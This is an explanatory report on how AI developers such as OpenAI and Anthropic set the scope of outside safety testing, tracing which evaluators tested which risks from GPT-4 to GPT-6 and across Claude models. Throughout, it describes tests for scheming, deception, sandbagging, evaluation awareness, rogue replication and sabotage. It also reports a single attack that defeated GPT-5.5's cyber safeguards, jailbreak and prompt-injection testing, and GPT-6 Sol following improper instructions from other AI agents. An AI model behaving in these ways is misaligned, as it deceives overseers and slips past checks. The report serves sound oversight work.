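# How AI developers choose which risks outside evaluators test

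## How outside tests of AI models are arranged and who sets their scope

External evaluation of AI models is testing or review by an organisation other than the developer. It usually happens shortly before a company releases a model, and it mainly concerns whether the model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. External evaluators are mostly small non-profits, specialist firms and government institutes. They examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies mostly invite evaluators voluntarily, so they have a large say in which kinds of harm, systems and questions the work covers.

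Most of what the public knows about outside testing comes from two kinds of company document. A frontier safety framework is a policy that names the severe risks a developer tracks and sets capability thresholds at which the developer is supposed to add safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the non-profit evaluator that first proposed such policies. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports the developer's tests and safeguards for a particular model. It is also where developers usually mention any outsiders who took part.

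A risk domain is a class of possible harm that testers treat as one subject. Three domains recur across the frameworks: biological weapons, often grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyberattacks; and AI research automation, the ability of AI to do or speed up the work of building better AI. The companies differ on which other domains they include, as a selection from METR's survey shows.

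| Company | Risks in its framework, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
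| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |

Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might lead to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued newer versions of their frameworks since this count.

Harms to users and to society are marginal in these lists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four categories for auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm. When they checked the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents, every seriously harmful incident involving frontier AI fell within these categories. Company policies fully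 covered only one of the four, information security.

### What an outside test can measure

Two evaluators can both work on "cyber" and learn different things. A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do, including when testers push it. The tester might put the model in a simulated network, give it tools and a budget, and see how far it gets. The size of the budget can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a tenfold increase in the text the model could process improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Such a score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because more effort might have raised it.

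A safeguard test examines the protections around a model, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a single attack pattern that defeated them across the malicious cyber requests in the test set. A disposition evaluation measures what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives its users or its developer. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others, because a model with strong filters may still have a dangerous capability, and a model with little hacking skill may still be inclined to lie.

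The OpenAI playbook covers capability claims, safeguard claims and comparisons between models. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and other tendencies. So methods for testing tendencies are less settled than methods for the other evaluations, even among the companies that commission tests of them.

Outside evaluators may also do a methodology review, in which they read the developer's own tests and reasoning and judge whether the conclusions follow, without running any tests themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the company trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It then asked outsiders to criticise the method and results, reasoning that few organisations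 beyond the large AI companies could repeat the work. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but OpenAI had chosen the experiment and ran it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives three purposes for outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's work, by repeating its tests or by reviewing its methods and its argument for safety. Robustness means using independent methods that the assessor selects, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means bringing in expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

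An outside evaluator's freedom depends heavily on the purpose of the test. In confirmation, the developer has already framed the question, and a reviewer who works within that frame will tend to find errors in the tests more readily than risks the developer never considered. Supplementation is closer to expert contracting. Only the independent methods give the evaluator much room, and even then the developer normally specifies the subject. The Frontier Model Forum adds that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold. This is circular because the estimate of that distance usually comes from the developer's internal tests and is one of the things an outsider would want to check.

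### How the scope narrows

A developer first decides in its framework which risks to track. If it does not track a risk, it has set no threshold for it, and no release decision depends on an outside result. Tracking a risk does not guarantee an outside test either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), and the companies themselves judge what is appropriate and feasible.

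The developer next decides whom to invite, which largely determines what gets tested, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio works on biological risk, Apollo Research concentrates on deception, and METR has built its own task suites for autonomy and AI research. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. A company that engages only SecureBio and a jailbreaking firm has in effect decided that no outsider will test for deception. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with access to non-public information worked mostly on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

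A contract then sets the specific question to be tested. According to the same authors, companies and evaluators almost always negotiate these contracts privately and case by case, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication. OpenAI has published excerpts from its own contracts, including a right to approve what evaluators publish. As a counterweight, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators founded in December 2025, has issued a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring, for credible independent evaluation, that evaluators have autonomy over scope, methods and how they present results.

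Adan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks or data within rules that someone else has set. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The published record shows no instance of Kenya running a model. A similar split can occur between an evaluator and a company. In the GPT-5.5 safeguard test, UK AISI devised the attack, but OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the attack had to unlock. The result is therefore less informative about misuse that nobody at OpenAI had thought to include.

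Evaluators who choose what to test still need the means to test it. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that control over design without control over infrastructure produced at most partial independence. The sample is small and the setting is different, but evaluators of unreleased models are in much the same position because they depend on the developer for access to the model.

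*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benefits and risks of outside testing depend on how much access evaluators get. With black-box access, they can only send the model requests and read its answers. That is often too little for a biology test, because it is hard to tell a model that refuses to help from one that can't. The usual remedy is a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds, for example, a limited view of the model's internal signals or the ability to train it further on chosen data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Both can reveal behaviour that questioning the model would miss, but they also raise the risk that trade secrets or dangerous details leak, which is developers' main reason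 for caution.

Short deadlines also favour testing for familiar risks over new ones. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, so they fall back on tests they already have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

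Reporting from July 2026 suggests that outside testers are still short of time and access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers describe having days to test a model where they once had weeks, and several evaluators having to share a single connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to the voluntary nature of the arrangement, in which companies give access to private models as a favour and "you have to stay on their good side." Chan does not allege that any evaluator has softened a finding. But the pressure could influence which questions evaluators think it wise to propose, and outsiders would have little chance of seeing this.

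Most outside evaluations have examined a version of the model through a remote interface, so they have not covered the company's internal monitoring or its own use of AI. Evaluators working inside companies are meant to examine both.

The last step is the published summary. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about method and sometimes without names. They accept that some omissions are sensible, since a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone who wants to cause harm, but conclude that this explains only part of what is missing. Even named evaluators may get little space. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the chapter on the model's behaviour has separate sections on testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which together take up about four pages.

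### What the developer does not control

Apollo did only preliminary work on testing Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment, although a reader who skims that card's contents list would assume it had done a full test. It found nothing egregious, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much "without substantial further experiments" (quoted in gentic.news, *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*). Apollo Research (2026) has since written that this recognition of tests, known as evaluation awareness, increasingly affects black-box tests for deception. Anthropic had picked a suitable evaluator for the question, but the available method could not answer it.

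Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce at perhaps a few hundred full-time people, with some 15 to 20 at Apollo and between 21 and 50 at METR. UK AISI is much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Evaluators with more potential work than their staff can handle choose which models to test based partly on how risky each seems and partly on what they expect to learn. The Frontier Model Forum likewise reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. The Forum represents developers, who have an interest in saying so. But the shortage is probably real, because Brundage and colleagues describe it too, and they want far more outside auditing than exists today. Developers also have some influence over the shortage,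 because they pay for part of the field and control the access through which evaluators gain experience.

A particular test can cost too much to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

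Governments have resources that private evaluators lack, and their institutes tend to specialise in risks that match national priorities and security expertise. For some weapons questions, these institutes may be the only realistic choice, because the relevant knowledge is classified and neither the developer nor a non-profit can lawfully hold it. A company can offer such an institute its model, but it cannot direct the institute to study emotional dependence instead of nerve agents, or require it to publish.

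### Reading the public record

A gap in outside testing can thus have several causes, and a system card seldom gives enough information to tell them apart. It may not even show whether there is a gap. The questionnaire in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a company survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, let a developer answer that it had commissioned outside testing and would list the organisations and risk domains, that it had used outside organisations but preferred not to name them, or that it had commissioned none.

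For any given model and risk domain, a careful reader can sort the public evidence in a similar way:

- **Outside test reported.** A public document connects an identifiable evaluator with the domain and describes what the evaluator did or found.
- **Outside test mentioned without detail.** The developer states that outsiders took part, but leaves out who they were, which risk they examined or what they did.
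- **None reported.** No public document mentions an outside test in that domain.

Coverage is the share of relevant risk domains with a publicly reported outside test. Measuring it requires knowing what work the evaluator did, because a methodology review or an abandoned attempt can easily be mistaken for a completed test. The paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to specify which risks a test addresses and why it was developed, which would remove much of the guesswork.

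"None reported" means that the documents, such as system cards, mention no outside test. One may still have taken place without the public knowing, because some contracts are confidential, some testers are unnamed and some government work is classified. A developer's own statement that it commissioned no tests, which the survey offered as an answer, would be much stronger evidence that none took place.

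## OpenAI: outside tests from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI named one outside organisation as a tester of GPT-4 in 2023, nine for GPT-5 in 2025 and five for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Outside testers first examined whether a model could act on its own, and later also tested biology, cyber and the strength of safeguards. The original concern has since grown to include AI research, and is now the only one of these four areas for which OpenAI reports no outside test.

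The table shows which outside evaluators tested each main model. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Irregular is a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs.

| Model | Autonomy and AI research | Biology, chemistry and cyber | Behaviour, safeguards and other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
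| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Alignment Research Center | Individual experts | Individual experts |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | METR | None named | Apollo Research |
| o1 (December 2024) | METR; US and UK institutes | US and UK institutes | Apollo Research |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | Pattern Labs; US and UK institutes | Apollo Research |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | SecureBio; Pattern Labs; CAISI; UK AISI | Apollo Research; Gray Swan; FAR.AI; CAISI; UK AISI; Microsoft |
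| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | None reported | SecureBio; Irregular; CAISI; UK AISI | Apollo Research; UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None reported | SecureBio; Irregular | UK AISI; Apollo Research; SecureBio; Gray Swan; four unnamed firms |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 (by November 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

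### The early cards

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without human help, and found that it largely could not. The team worked with early versions, could not train the model further, and never saw the version OpenAI released. More than fifty individual specialists also probed GPT-4 on subjects including cybersecurity and biological risk.

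In 2024 METR examined GPT-4o's autonomy, and Apollo Research examined its capacity for scheming, which means using deception to pursue hidden aims. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* presents this work as third-party assessment of dangerous capabilities. For o1, the US and UK government institutes also ran joint tests of biology, cyber and AI development. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 who had tested o3, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and both government institutes, and described their work as an additional layer of validation for key risks. So the outside evaluators' main role was to check conclusions that OpenAI had reached, or would reach, through its own tests.

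### Nine outside bodies and GPT-5

For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute listed nine outside bodies in its November 2025 comparison of AI companies. Four of them worked mainly on what the model could do or tended to do:

- **SecureBio** studied biological risk, using fixed question sets, tasks that the model carried out as an agent, long written answers and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help.
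- **Pattern Labs** tested three cyber skills: evading detection, attacking a simulated network, and finding and exploiting software flaws.
- **METR** examined the automation of AI research, rogue replication and strategic sabotage.
- **Apollo Research** looked for covert and deceptive actions.

Gray Swan and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested safeguards. Gray Swan used its public competition platform to test for jailbreaks related to biological weapons and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. FAR.AI stress-tested the biological safeguards and the whole system. The two government institutes tested both capabilities and safeguards in cyber, biology and chemistry.

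The ninth body, Microsoft's AI Red Team, examined frontier harms, content safety and psychosocial harms. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models to its customers, so it gains from a successful launch. The red team was also the only one of the nine bodies with a stated remit for psychological harm. Its staff may well have done careful work, but readers can't compare that work on psychological harm with the work of a tester that has no commercial stake.

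OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the outside assessors received early and near-final versions of the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. Testing that model makes sense for risks such as weapons or hacking, where the most capable component matters most, but it is less suitable for harms in everyday conversation, because most users' questions went to the fast model.

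The longest continuous access any evaluator had was between two and three weeks. Some evaluators could use versions with the safety filters off, or a helpful-only version. All the outside tests finished after OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff. The tests could inform the decision to release the model to the public, but they came too late to inform the decision to use it inside the company, where a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself would first have the opportunity to do so.

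### What METR and Pattern Labs found

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe through AI research automation, rogue replication or strategic sabotage. The threshold for research automation was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates further AI progress. Rogue replication means that a model maintains copies of itself outside human control, and strategic sabotage means that it deliberately undermines the work of the people relying on it.

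METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through any of the three. An important part of the evidence was the model's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours on software tasks, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. A model at that level can be a useful assistant, but it is far from able to run the long, uncertain projects that make up most AI research. The argument weakens as the measured horizon approaches the level of concern, so it has to be made again as models improve.

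Pattern Labs reached a similarly reassuring result on cybersecurity, judging that GPT-5 could not automate a complete cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Automating such operations is one of the ways a model can reach the "High" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework, so these outside tests addressed the question that OpenAI's decision about safeguards depended on.

### Three forms of outside work

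In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI divides outside work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. It can report all three in a system card as outside involvement.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods and makes its own claim about a particular capability. OpenAI calls this open-ended testing, which seems a fair description of the methods, but the company still largely chose the subjects. For GPT-5, it "coordinated" assessments across key risk areas: long-horizon autonomy, scheming and deception, the feasibility of planning laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity.

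OpenAI gave these teams more than ordinary access. Cyber and biology testers used versions of the model with and without safety measures, and several organisations could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Reading this reasoning helps testers detect sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability, because its answers alone can look the same as a weak model's.

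Expert probing is narrower. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of biology experts to work through scenarios with a helpful-only model. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The aim was to check OpenAI's claims about "novice uplift", the extra ability a beginner gains from the model. The experts devised the scenarios, but OpenAI posed the question and designed the survey.

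OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on OpenAI to invite them again.

### Why gpt-oss received a review

In the gpt-oss review, outsiders criticised OpenAI's own attempt to make its downloadable model dangerous. OpenAI wanted to find out whether a malicious actor could bring the model up to the "High" level in biology or cyber by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on chosen material. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the training method, and collected their recommendations. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can therefore see where the reviewers and the company disagreed,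 which most system cards don't show.

OpenAI did not commission independent tests because few outsiders could have matched its training, and a weaker attempt would have revealed little about the worst case. That is a persuasive reason for a developer to train the dangerous version itself, but it could still have outsiders test that version with questions the developer has never seen. OpenAI does not discuss this option in its post. It writes that it hopes to extend methodology reviews to other areas where outsiders cannot practically run the evaluations, which becomes relevant again with AI research automation.

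### Who approves publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the same post let evaluators use their findings for non-commercial research, academic, scientific and educational purposes, provided they do not reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Evaluators must also submit the work for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing" before publishing anything.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its grounds for refusal. The definition of confidential information is also broad, covering the outputs of non-public models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. Non-public models include versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. Evaluators often work on early snapshots, so their results may remain confidential even after the finished model launches.

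Confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, and non-commercial research may use results from a generally available version. The Future of Life Institute likewise reports that evaluators may publish without approval after release if they test the deployed model independently. For the system card, OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their findings so that they can confirm its accuracy, but OpenAI makes the final decision about what the card includes.

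METR disclosed that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the GPT-5 evaluation and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the report. METR added that no other report on its website had been subject to such approval. A legal team has an obvious role in protecting confidential material, but the communications team's role is less obvious, because its normal job is to look after the company's public image. Evaluators also face a trade-off, because inside information lets them answer harder questions but gives the company a stronger claim to control what they publish.

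None of this shows that OpenAI has suppressed a finding. METR and Irregular published reports on GPT-5, and Apollo published one on o1. Some published findings are unflattering. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that a later OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best-performing models refused more than 90%. But an approval right can affect what evaluators publish even if OpenAI never rejects a draft, if evaluators leave out whatever they expect it to reject.

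### GPT-5.5 and the missing test of AI research

OpenAI's outside testing had a good reputation by the time the company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among nine companies for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", although the grade was only a C+. The GPT-5.5 system card largely supports this praise in biology and cyber, where the tests were detailed and varied.

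SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April. On fixed questions about biology, the later version outscored every human expert in the comparison. Results on practical tasks were less conclusive, partly because the model often refused. OpenAI reports in the card that SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals. SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations because the released model differed slightly from the versions it had tested. CAISI, working with other parts of the US government, examined whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in this ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

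Irregular's results show how much the models' cyber abilities had improved since GPT-5. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 gave significant help to novice and moderately skilled attackers and could assist even highly skilled ones. UK AISI tested the model on a simulated corporate network that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours to break through, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts. CAISI's experts, however, saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws.

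The three judgements are separate, but the evidence behind them overlaps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI built its advanced tasks with Irregular and another security firm. If those tasks missed some kind of attack, Irregular's own tests might miss it too. Agreement between UK AISI and Irregular is therefore somewhat weaker confirmation than readers might assume from a list of testers.

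Compared with GPT-5, four names are missing from the GPT-5.5 tests: Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft and METR. OpenAI does mention external red-teaming of its cyber safeguards, without identifying the testers, so outsiders may still have done the kind of work that Gray Swan and FAR.AI did. Apollo again tested for scheming and sabotage. METR's main subject has no such replacement. For AI self-improvement, which is OpenAI's name for AI research automation and one of the three risk categories in its framework, OpenAI reports four tests, all internal:

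- **Monorepo-Bench** asks the model to reproduce code changes in a large internal repository.
- **MLE-Bench** uses machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle.
- **The research debugging evaluation** contains 41 real errors from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
- **OpenAI-Proof Q&A** contains 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

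OpenAI used these tests to rule out its "High" level, which it defines as the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. The card's paragraph stating this conclusion names the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, most likely because the text was carried over from the previous card. The error is small, and the reported scores do cover GPT-5.5, but an outside reader of the argument would be expected to catch it.

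A more serious weakness emerged later, when OpenAI replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained that some of the test's problems had turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. The best of the compared models had scored just 5.8%, partly because of this fault. The score was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the models were nowhere near replacing a research engineer. The other results may still have justified the conclusion about GPT-5.5, since it solved only about half of the debugging problems. But an outsider with access to the test could have found the fault before OpenAI relied on it.

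OpenAI gives no reason in the GPT-5.5 card for the lack of an outside test. In a November 2025 post, it had listed AI self-improvement among the key areas for independent evaluation, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and scheming, so it had not publicly ruled the subject unsuitable. Secrecy may explain why outsiders did not rerun three of the four tests, which draw on OpenAI's private code and experiments, but it would not explain why no outsider ran its own tests, as METR had done for GPT-5. METR may also have lacked staff, preferred other work or objected to the terms. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

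A methodology review would have been the natural substitute. OpenAI recommends one when outsiders cannot practically run an evaluation, which seems to be the case for tests built from a company's private research. The card includes no such review. Outsiders tested GPT-5 in all three categories of OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.5 in two.

### GPT-6: one outside test of a "Critical" capability

For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that UK AISI tested alignment and monitorability (how well people or automated monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour), and that Apollo tested for sandbagging. This marks a shift towards outside testing of what models tend to do, which continued with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

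Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI reports that only one outside organisation, Irregular, tested Astra's hacking ability, compared with three for GPT-5.5, which had a lower rating. UK AISI worked on Astra's alignment and monitorability instead, and OpenAI does not mention CAISI's involvement. In the card, UK AISI refers to cyber evaluations it intends to carry out, so more testing may have taken place than the card shows.

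Irregular's findings also differ from OpenAI's. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into the official release of a widely used browser and gain higher privileges in a hardened operating system. The model started with little more than a stated goal and standard research tools.

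OpenAI's internal results were more alarming than the external ones and fit the "Critical" rating better, which counts against the suspicion that developers always understate risk. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 29 hours, with up to 64 subordinate agents, and then for another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. An outside evaluator with a few days and a limited budget might easily have missed the capability that decided the rating.

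Other evaluators were also short of time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and UK AISI could not complete its tests of monitorability in settings where the model acts as an agent. At least one evaluator had more than two weeks with GPT-5. These organisations did different jobs, so the figures do not establish a trend, but three days is little time to test the behaviour of a model that often recognises when it is being tested.

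In biology, SecureBio recorded its highest scores so far on a test of practical virology knowledge. It also saw the first response to earn full marks on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, though its experts doubted whether the method would work reliably in practice. On safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This is a large improvement on the 66.2% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is below the figure of over 90% that SecureBio had given for the best models. The system card does not include that higher figure.

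Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra, and Gray Swan tested its resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI does not name the four firms, but it describes their access and how it judged their attempts. The firms could invent their own attacks, but OpenAI decided what counted as a success. A jailbreak had to get the model to give forbidden help without greatly reducing its ability, and for cyber OpenAI measured this with a benchmark it had selected. No firm found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

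OpenAI again reports only internal tests for AI self-improvement and again gives no reason. Astra solved 78% of the research debugging problems, up from about half for GPT-5.5. OpenAI still places Astra below the "High" level, but the margin appears to be narrowing on one of the most important tests. METR's reassurance about GPT-5 depended on that model being far from the point of concern, so it cannot simply be applied to a model this much stronger.

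The Astra card's appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models released later in September, reports no outside tests. OpenAI found neither model clearly more capable in cyber than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be why it did not ask outsiders to measure capabilities again. Behaviour is harder to infer from a related model. In one of OpenAI's own tests, models could find a message board that exposed them to improper instructions from other AI agents. Astra never followed the instructions, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 11% of the cases where it found the board. Outside results on Astra's behaviour are therefore weak evidence of how Sol behaves.

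The public record of outside tests covers only models before GPT-6.2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, including a card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, but no card for GPT-6.2. Outsiders may have tested GPT-6.2, but neither OpenAI nor an evaluator has published anything about such tests.

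## Anthropic: outside tests of Claude and reviews of single report sections

Anthropic has outsiders test its Claude models, usually shortly before release, and review its written risk assessments. Reviewers read a whole assessment or a single section and publish a judgement on its argument. METR does both testing and reviewing. In 2026 it tested three successive Claude models for AI research automation. OpenAI reports no outside test of GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 in that domain.

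The table lists outside tests for which the tester and the domain are known. Some rows may be incomplete.

| Model | Domain | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (October 2024) | Biology, cyber, AI development and safeguards | US and UK institutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Misalignment | Apollo Research |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Misalignment | UK AISI; Apollo Research |
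| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Behaviour, including misalignment | UK AISI; Apollo Research (preliminary work only); Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Cyber | UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Biology | Experts recruited for the purpose |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AI research automation | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Cyber | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AI research automation | METR |
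| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | AI research automation | METR |

### Two models, two sets of domains

The Future of Life Institute, in its 2025 comparison, named two external evaluators for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both worked on misalignment. UK AISI used an early snapshot of the model to study threats such as self-preservation and evaluation awareness. Apollo looked for strategic deception and scheming. The institute listed no outside tester for CBRN weapons, cyber operations or autonomous AI research, the three risks in Anthropic's framework at the time. On this account, outsiders tested the model's tendencies but not the capabilities covered by the framework's thresholds.

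The institute's 2026 sheet on Claude Opus 4.7 shows nearly the opposite pattern. It lists UK AISI for cyber, recruited experts for biology, and only internal work for AI research automation. UK AISI appears on both sheets but for different kinds of test, so a reader could not tell from its name alone whether anyone outside Anthropic had looked for deception or for hacking skill. The biology experts provide weaker outside coverage than UK AISI because recruited experts, like the panel OpenAI invited for GPT-5, normally work on a question the company has set.

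The domains that outside organisations test seem to vary from model to model, and the public documents do not explain how Anthropic chooses them. The difference between the two sheets does not appear to be a simple switch from outside tests of behaviour to outside tests of capability, since three outside organisations worked on the behaviour of Opus 4.6, a model released between the two.

The terms for testing Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic some control over what the public learned. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators could publish independently after Anthropic reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and Anthropic wrote its own summary of their main findings. Evaluators also sent their initial findings to Anthropic, which tried to reproduce them on other versions of the model. The evaluators used settings that kept Anthropic from storing their questions or the model's answers.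 This protects the tests, because a developer that stored the questions could train later models on them, even by accident.

### METR's tests for AI research automation

METR's work on the Mythos models fills the gap that the Opus 4.7 sheet shows. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research. Mythos 5 solved several that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

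METR had hoped to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability, but its tasks were not hard enough. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

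For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) shifted to relying mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the company's team that tracks AI research capabilities. METR also ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for 10 business days. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 is appropriate for most evaluations.

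Relying on the developer's evidence makes sense once an outsider's tests are too easy for a model. Anthropic can observe the model on real research over weeks, which METR can't replicate in a few days. But as a result, an outside test reported in a system card is now partly a review of Anthropic's own information. If Anthropic's benchmarks missed an important ability, METR's few tests might miss it too.

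For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined access to the model with information from Anthropic. It believed the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's general-release models, on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR made these observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then it had completed a separate assessment inside Anthropic with much more internal information. It referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

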